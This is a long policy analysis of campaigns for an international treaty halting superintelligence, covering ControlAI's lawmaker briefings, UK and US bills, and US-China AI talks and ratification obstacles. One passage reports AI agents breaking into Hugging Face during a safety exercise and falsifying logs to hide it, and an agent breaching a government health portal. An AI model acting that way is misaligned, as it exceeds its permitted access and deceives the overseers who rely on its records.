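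One reader objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time until they gave in. The reply was that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with this, and that heavy penalties for leaving might help. That seems optimistic. The countries whose export bans would hurt most, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, depend on the United States for their defence, and American export rules already cover many of ASML's machines. An export ban would also work slowly, because the superpowers could keep using the chips they had. Middle powers probably could not force a halt this way, but a group that included those three could make a halt a condition of cooperating on chips, which would at least give them a say in the terms.

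## How the groups plan to get from a campaign to a signed treaty

Campaign groups cannot propose a treaty themselves, so they need a government to do it. ControlAI wants to persuade lawmakers first and have national bans build pressure for an international agreement. PauseAI wants to reach one through an international summit. MIRI's plan starts with the United States and China and adds other countries later. Only ControlAI has produced measurable results, mostly in Britain.

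### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is to write policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. ControlAI says any citizen or organisation can follow the plan independently.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti writes that countries will not spend money and diplomatic influence on a treaty until their leaders understand the danger (Andrea, 2026). He says that once enough countries take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, they can ban it at home and form a coalition, with inspections and sanctions like those used against nuclear proliferation.

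The table shows how far the briefings have got. All the figures come from ControlAI itself or from people who work with it.

| Date | Lawmakers briefed | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 200 | Over 110 in the UK |
| March 2026 | 279, plus more than 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 in the UK |
| May 2026 | Not given as a total | 125 in the UK |
| August 2026 | Over 400 in the US, UK, Canada and Germany | Over 125 in the UK and over 30 in Canada |

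*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the most detailed account of the British campaign. lgonza, who wrote it, belongs to a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. Of the campaign's 125 supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sit in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff recruited them in 16 months, starting with no contacts. Around 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The rate would probably be lower among other politicians, because people who agree to a meeting tend to be more open to the message.

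The statement they signed also does not mention a ban or an international agreement. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A letter of September 2026 is a better measure of support for ControlAI's goal, because in it more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories include 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

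lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds its speed at or near the top. Two of the eight show how little the number of supporters can reveal about the outcome. Friends of the Earth launched a campaign for a climate law in 2005, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Another group, Zero Hour, has signed up 246 parliamentarians since 2020 for a stronger climate and nature bill, but MPs adjourned the debate on it in January 2025 and it went no further. The difference was that the government adopted the first campaign's idea.

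In Britain the government negotiates treaties, and Parliament can at most withhold its agreement to ratification, so ControlAI needs ministers more than it needs a majority of MPs. It had recruited about 46 MPs by May 2026, and at that pace it would take another eight years to reach the 326 needed for a majority in the Commons. But ministers are the people it has reached least. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

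### Bills in London and Washington

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, and require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. On 8 September he introduced a full ban, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, give the state powers over "precursors" that might lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

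The government does not support the bill. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets any backbench MP make a short case for a new law, and Parliament set the second reading for 13 November. Bills of this kind mainly draw attention to an issue, and they rarely become law without the government's help because MPs debate them on a few Fridays a year and usually run out of time.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, says that ControlAI advised on it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes, in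 *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 training operations, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The elections in November improved those odds. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be very hard. The bill was still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends. According to TechRadar's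 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders told reporters that he would revive it in January.

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the Supreme Court said in 2015 that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties, so Congress can urge him to seek one but cannot make him do it, even by passing a law over his veto. ControlAI's route through legislatures therefore depends on the head of government agreeing in both countries.

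If countries pass national laws first, negotiators may also have to reconcile different definitions of superintelligence. The British bill defines it by its ability to neutralise or get around the human authorities of the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The American bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A specialised hacking system might meet only the British definition. ControlAI could reduce this problem by giving every country the same text, and it has shared its own draft with congressional offices in both parties. That draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, so it would probably be easier to pass than the general pause Sanders wants.

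Miotti's account of what comes after the first national law has become more specific. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an agreement that members verify, using sanctions and export controls to deter everyone else. In September, he proposed starting with agreements between pairs of countries in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. This is closer to MIRI's route than the Direct Institutional Plan was, because it relies on a superpower to lead.

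### What the polls measure

ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025. Time magazine reported that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models. The second proposal is close to what ControlAI wants, though it is easier to agree with a ban when the question does not mention its drawbacks.

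Americans report similar worries in polls. Wiblin says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He gives no sample, but the four-in-five figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. PauseAI claims on its page that between 64% and 69% of the American public support a pause, but does not quote the question.

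These answers show that a government would not lose many votes by supporting regulation. They are much weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because people who want safety rules may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a limit on new models for decades. They also don't show how much voters care. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in deciding the November elections. In the same elections, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

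### Summits and treaties that nobody can veto

In the October 2024 version of its plan, PauseAI expected a treaty to come out of a summit of world leaders. It pointed to the 2023 British AI Safety Summit and two more that governments had planned. The summits have not led to a treaty. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it did not commit them to negotiate anything. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even the closing statement.

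A summit usually lasts a day or two, and its host chooses the agenda. Negotiating a treaty requires a mandate, a chair, a draft and a voting rule, and a summit could provide these only if the leaders agreed to start negotiations. PauseAI seems to have reached the same conclusion, which would explain why later versions of its proposal include a process without vetoes.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons came out of such a process. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and campaigners wrote a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, and Costa Rica submitted it to the UN, which circulated it to every member. The draft was as ambitious as MIRI's. It would have banned the weapons, dismantled them in phases and created an agency to verify compliance. The nuclear powers were not interested, and nobody negotiated on the text.

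Campaigners later gave up waiting for the nuclear powers and asked the other countries to adopt a simpler ban. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations, under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt the result. The negotiations began in March 2017 with a Costa Rican diplomat as chair, and in July 122 countries voted for the treaty. It forbids nearly the same acts as the model convention, from developing the weapons to threatening their use. But the treaty leaves most of the work of verifying disarmament to an authority that its parties would choose later. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 countries had ratified it.

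None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." The only country to vote against the treaty was the Netherlands, which belongs to NATO and so relies on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would face similar pressure if an AI treaty were negotiated without the United States.

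Removing the veto therefore made a treaty possible, but it did not make the most important countries accept it. That may still have been worth doing for nuclear weapons, because supporters hope the treaty will make the bomb less respectable over time, and the world can wait for that. A halt on superintelligence is too urgent for a slow approach, and a ban signed by 120 countries without the United States and China would have little effect on frontier AI development.

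A more encouraging difference is that the nuclear ban asked the nuclear powers to give up weapons they already had and thought made them safer, whereas no country has superintelligence yet. The campaigners also think that no country would be safer with it. A majority treaty might persuade a hesitant superpower more easily before the technology exists, but only if that superpower's government came to share the campaigners' view.

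### MIRI's six stages

MIRI's plan starts with the United States and China, neither of which supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The leaders of the United States and China make a joint declaration, and both countries start tracking chips |
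| 2. Communication | Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year, and give notice of major training runs |
| 3. Commitments | The two countries negotiate the limits in the draft and test ways to verify them |
| 4. The agreement | The draft's measures take effect, with other countries included |
| 5. Preparation | The world works on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power |
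| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it, using the solutions found in stage 5 |

The first declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Scher and colleagues present this as an extension of the 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries would give up little by making the promise, but it would be almost impossible to verify, since an attacker can hide its identity and its use of AI. The promise would mostly be useful for getting the two leaders to treat AI as a subject for agreements.

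The annual reports in the second stage would describe the purpose and abilities of each country's most consequential systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out model weights and algorithms. A good precedent for giving notice of training runs is a 1988 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement did not limit missiles, but it made a test harder to mistake for an attack. Notices of training runs would also let each side check what it was told against its satellite images, which would give both sides practice in the checks that a treaty needs.

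However, a notice that an American company was about to start the largest training run in history might encourage a Chinese company to start a larger one, whereas a missile test does not usually make the other side rush to build a bigger missile. The second stage could therefore speed up the race if the third did not follow soon. Introducing the notices together with a temporary cap on the size of training runs would be safer.

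The step from the second stage to the third is also the largest. In the second, the two countries only exchange information, while in the third they must agree to stop their most valuable industry from advancing. Scher and colleagues are right that arms control has usually developed in stages, but it has also usually been slow. START I took nine years to negotiate. Over such a period, better algorithms would make a training limit agreed at the start almost useless, so the negotiators would have to settle the limit last.

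In another appendix, Scher and colleagues list preparations governments could make now, without an agreement, such as mapping where AI chips are, funding pilot projects that use satellite data to look for data centres, setting up hotlines, and researching tamper-resistant devices for chips. They also ask governments not to build covert data centres. Most of these steps would be useful even without a treaty, which makes them easier to justify to a sceptical finance ministry.

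### Who would table the draft

None of the three routes is complete. The table shows what each provides for the formal steps that turn a text into binding law.

| Route | Who would propose the text | Forum | What brings it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A government that has passed or backed a ban | Deals between pairs of countries, or the G20 | Not in the Direct Institutional Plan; Miotti's 2023 draft requires two ratifications |
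| PauseAI | Not specified | A summit, or in later versions a new process | Not specified |
| MIRI | The United States and China | Talks between the two | The draft's last articles mention entry into force without defining it |

Among the groups, only ControlAI's supporters have named a country and a date, Britain in 2027. Britain could use the G20 to raise the subject with the American and Chinese leaders, but the G20 works by consensus and issues declarations rather than treaties, so at best it could agree to open negotiations elsewhere. If Britain refused, a smaller government could submit a draft treaty to the UN, as Costa Rica did in 1997. That would take little effort and give the text official status, and Miotti's 2023 draft already has the required form.

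MIRI's sequence begins once both leaders want an agreement, so it lacks the steps that would lead them to want one. Scher and colleagues think the political will would come if leaders understood the risk. ControlAI is trying to create that understanding through briefings, though so far it has mostly briefed legislators who cannot negotiate a treaty. The two plans fit together fairly well, with ControlAI's covering the start and MIRI's the later stages. PauseAI's protests could add public pressure in support of both.

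MIRI's draft treaty has no clause on entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that does not settle this question takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound. That rule would suit the first two members in MIRI's plan, but if twenty countries had joined the talks, any one of them could delay the halt. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this problem because its own terms require ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, currently have no ratification in force, and the treaty has still not taken effect.

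With Miotti's threshold of two ratifications, a treaty between Britain and Canada would take effect as soon as both ratified it, and their companies would stop while the American and Chinese ones continued. A better rule might require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of any other states. Either the United States or China could then keep the treaty from taking effect, but a halt would not work without both of them anyway. Countries that wanted to move earlier could agree to apply some parts provisionally, such as reporting their chips and sharing data with one another, without stopping their own developers before the United States and China stopped theirs.

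## Whether the United States and China could accept such a treaty

The United States and China would both have to agree to a halt, and neither government has proposed one. In 2026 they began official talks about the dangers of AI, while the United States kept tightening its limits on the chips China can use.

### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". That position rules out PauseAI's agency and the commission in *A Narrow Path*. The MIRI draft conflicts with it slightly less, because its council could not outvote the United States.

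The administration resists foreign power over American AI, but it does not oppose all verification. In the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to check compliance.

Trump opposed a slowdown again on 26 September 2026, the day after China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a state visit to Washington. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China "by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

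Three days later Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or test method, so the companies choose who checks them and how.

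The accord does not limit how capable a model may be. Its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The audits could also be useful practice for a treaty, which would require companies to let outsiders examine their most valuable work.

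On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. An ordinary chatbot now counts as super intelligence in official American usage, which is awkward for the campaigners because a treaty "banning superintelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI. China has avoided the argument. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and still calls the subject artificial intelligence.

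### What Beijing wants

China wants international rules for AI, but not rules that would stop anyone from building stronger models. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use the technology. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

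Chinese officials also want the UN to have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman repeated this on 28 September while praising the new talks with Washington.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Campaigners could build on that, since their main objection to superintelligence is that nobody could control it. But a government could endorse human control and still pursue superintelligence if it trusted its own engineers to control it.

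China's most urgent complaint is about chips. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

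A halt might disrupt China's economic plans less than one would expect. Under its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Meeting that target would mostly mean spreading existing technology, which the MIRI draft allows.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the aim was a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, advised keeping chip exports out of the talks to improve the atmosphere. But the two governments held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports,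 so tariffs and superintelligence were on the same agenda.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the two countries made the dialogue a standing arrangement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the same AI terms and adds that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The close match matters because governments often describe the same summit differently.

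In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major operation by itself. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when Head Topics described it. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no formal round of the dialogue. The two presidents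 are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These steps cover part of the first of MIRI's six stages and one piece of the second. The promise about military decisions resembles the joint declaration that opens the first stage, and the incident channel is a simple form of the secure communications in the second. But the first stage also has both countries tracking chips to prepare for an agreement. The United States is building tracking systems that would suit this purpose, but it uses them to keep chips from China.

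Even the incident channel needs work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a threshold for telling each other. California's law on frontier AI gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An attack by AI agents could be over long before a report on that schedule reached Beijing. Either side might also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023, when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

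### What each would find hardest

Foreign inspectors are a problem for both governments. American data centres hold customers' files and company secrets, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Yet international inspectors already visit chemical plants in both countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

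China has also accepted American inspectors after objecting on grounds of sovereignty. For years it refused to let American regulators see the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually have expelled those companies from American exchanges. Two years later China let the inspectors work in Hong Kong, and in December 2022 the regulators said they had complete access. Audit files are much less sensitive than model weights, and the companies had a lot of money at stake, but the case suggests that Beijing's objection to inspectors is negotiable if it gets enough in return.

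Monitoring devices inside chips might be harder to accept than human inspectors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chips, citing calls by American legislators for chips that report their location. Beijing would probably suspect any device that an American company designed, including those that use the licensing and timing methods researchers consider promising.

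The largest disadvantage for Washington is losing the American lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own plan, which they say "cedes the U.S. technological lead". That seems too strong for the first years, because American companies would keep the best existing models and the ceiling on training would stop Chinese companies from building equals. Washington would give up the chance to get further ahead. Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A halt would partly address that worry by stopping Chinese models from improving too, but it would not satisfy an administration that wants to dominate the technology for its own sake.

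The freeze would suit China less than the United States. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", so equal limits on chip research would preserve the gap. China has refused equal terms like these before. In 2020 it stayed out of nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, and one of its officials said it would gladly join if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's level. Trump called for three-way nuclear talks again in September 2026, according to the White House fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but they are not among the eight agreed outcomes that Xinhua lists.

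Negotiators could let Chinese companies catch up with chips already on sale elsewhere and forbid either country to go beyond them. This would leave China better able to race ahead if the treaty collapsed. Washington could instead offer China the chips themselves. The draft presumes that members may sell AI chips to one another for use at monitored sites, which would undo the rule of 16 November. This may be the most valuable thing the United States has to offer, but its value is falling. China may already buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" because China is trying to build its own supply.

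Rule by two states contradicts what each government says in public. Trump would have to give Beijing a veto over the rules for American companies. China would have to explain to the 28 countries it recruited in Shanghai why two states should replace the UN. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama that China disagreed with the idea of a "G2". Trump has no such reservations and used the term for his meeting with Xi in October 2025. Beijing might accept the power if the arrangement had a more modest name and the backing of a UN resolution, but China would lose some standing as the champion of poorer countries.

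Taiwan would need its own arrangement, and Beijing could demand concessions in return. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which is long-standing American policy. If China made a halt conditional on something new, such as an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, many people in Washington with no opinion about AI would oppose the treaty.

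### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. If Democrats hold 56 seats from January, as Wiblin reports, and all of them vote for it, it still needs 11 Republican votes. That is difficult but has happened before. In December 2010, 13 Republicans voted for New START, which passed by 71 to 26.

The Senate usually attaches conditions when it consents to a treaty. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, one condition was that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. The following year Congress let the president refuse an inspection that he thought threatened national security, though the convention gives members no such right. Senators would probably want the president to have the same power under an AI treaty. The MIRI draft already provides it through a veto over inspections, which weakens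 verification but might be what gets the treaty through the Senate.

A Senate vote against a treaty can also do lasting damage. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests. Opponents of an AI treaty could make that argument more strongly, since MIRI itself doubts that its 16-chip threshold can be reliably enforced. China has not ratified the test ban either, and most observers think it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

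There are two ways around the two-thirds rule. Congress can approve an agreement by an ordinary joint resolution, as it did in 1972 with the first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles. Today that would take a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. With 56 Democrats, that means four Republicans instead of 11. A president can also make an agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, so China would be unwise to dismantle anything on such a promise.

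Ratification would be simpler in China, where the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes on treaties and is very unlikely to reject one that Xi wanted.

### Why they might agree

The best argument for a treaty is that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be as bad for its makers as for their rivals. Scher and colleagues cite two AI executives who have warned of the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and in 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both companies signed the White House accord, and a president who would ignore a campaign group might listen to them.

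A government could want a halt without accepting that argument. MIRI points out that a halt would also limit misuse and mass unemployment. Bessent has said he is concerned about runaway agents and about non-state actors having cyber or biological weapons, which are closer to those risks than to extinction.

Enemies have also changed course quickly. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed the treaty eliminating its intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 more closely resembles a treaty halting superintelligence. Both countries were developing missile defences, and military planners wanted them, but the two agreed not to build nationwide systems because each feared what would happen if the other had one. They kept to the treaty for thirty years, except that the Soviet Union built a large radar that broke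 the rules and eventually agreed to tear it down.

Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave the two governments something concrete to discuss. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo expects break-ins by autonomous agents to be among the events that lead one country to warn the other.

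After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took until only the end of September to negotiate a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day it was open for signature, but they went on building reactors. The dialogue of 2026 has followed the same pattern so far, since alarm about the agents has produced a plan for warnings but no limit on the companies that make the agents.

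The developers' own calls for restraint go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". These statements weaken the objection that ignorant politicians would be imposing a halt on an unwilling industry. But they fall far short of supporting the MIRI draft, because pacing means advancing more slowly, while the draft would set the limit well below the present frontier. The industry is also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

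### Why they might refuse

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a government's view of the risk and of its rival. Suppose that it values winning the race at 10, losing at −10, a catastrophe at −100, and a halt that everyone obeys at 0. If *w* is its chance of winning and *p* the chance that whoever wins causes a catastrophe, then racing is worth

(1 − *p*) × (20*w* − 10) − 100*p*.

A country that gives itself a 90% chance of winning should prefer the halt once it puts *p* above about 7%. If it also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival will cheat and build superintelligence during the halt, the halt is worth

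0.2 × [(1 − *p*) × (−10) − 100*p*],

and *p* has to exceed 11% before the halt looks better. So a confident leader who accepted the common estimate of 10% would sign a treaty it trusted and refuse one it didn't. A country that expected to lose would sign either. These numbers are invented and governments do not reason this neatly, but they suggest that the leader is the one that campaigners most need to persuade, and that good verification can matter as much as fear.

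The trailing country may not expect to lose, however. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

There is good reason for distrust. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and the AI plans are much stronger on inspection. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place might make the breakout time too short for anyone to intervene. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's team kept the chips so that people could go on using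 existing AI. Keeping them makes the treaty more attractive but also easier to break.

The present goodwill also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A halt might have to last for decades, but Trump is 80 and has two years left in office, and Xi is 73. Their trade truce currently runs until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip rules and the changed politics in Washington to test it.

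A halt could also cause large losses in the stock market. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, largely because investors expected AI to keep advancing. If a halt cut that value in half, its shareholders, many of them ordinary people saving for retirement, would lose $2.5 trillion, about 8% of a year's American output. The loss might be smaller, because chips would still be useful for running existing models. But a president would see markets fall on the day he signed the treaty, and could never show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

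Neither government has said that it believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their shared language about risks, incidents and human control fits the view that AI is an ordinary dangerous technology, like aviation or nuclear power. The events of 2026 therefore only partly test MIRI's hope that leaders who understood the risk would be willing to stop. The two governments are more worried than before and have responded with talks, while insisting on their right to compete.

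### What they could negotiate now

The table sorts the main provisions by how likely the two governments are to negotiate them on the evidence of late November 2026.

| Provision | Prospect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Agreed in principle | Matching American and Chinese statements in September |
| Human control of military decisions | Agreed orally | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
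| Comparing ways to test models | Good | Bessent expects it, and six American companies have accepted outside evaluation |
| Keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals | Fairly good | Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May |
| Notice of large training runs | Possible | Cold War notices of missile launches, but neither government has asked for it |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | Poor, unless China gets chips in return | China's concession on audit records |
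| Joint tracking of chips | Poor | The November chip rule and China's suspicion of Nvidia |
| Shared council with vetoes | Very poor | American rejection of global governance, and China's preference for the UN |
| Limits on chip research | Very poor | China's effort to build its own chips |
| Ceiling on training | None at present | Trump's refusal to brake, and no such limit in China's proposals |

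Giving notice of training runs looks like the best next step, because it would be a small burden and officials could send the notices through the incident channel. They could start with the test results that Bessent wants to compare, and add the size and date of the run that produced each model. American companies would object that this told Chinese competitors when to expect a new product. Giving notice only a day or so ahead, as under the missile agreement, could limit the damage.

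Inspections could come next if the two governments linked them to trade. For instance, the United States might license better chips for a few Chinese data centres if American inspectors could visit them. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to Head Topics. Attaching inspections to those sales would test the method on a small scale. China would probably demand visits to some American sites in return, and Washington's response would show whether it objects to all inspections or only to those of American sites.

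The ceiling on training is different because no smaller version of it is under discussion. The White House accord could in time become law, but that law would cover monitoring and audits, and China's proposed organisation is meant to spread AI. A temporary cap somewhat above the largest existing runs would be easier to sign than a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since no company would have to give up anything it had already done. It would not satisfy MIRI, but the two governments would have to settle how to count the operations and who may check them, as they would for any lower limit.
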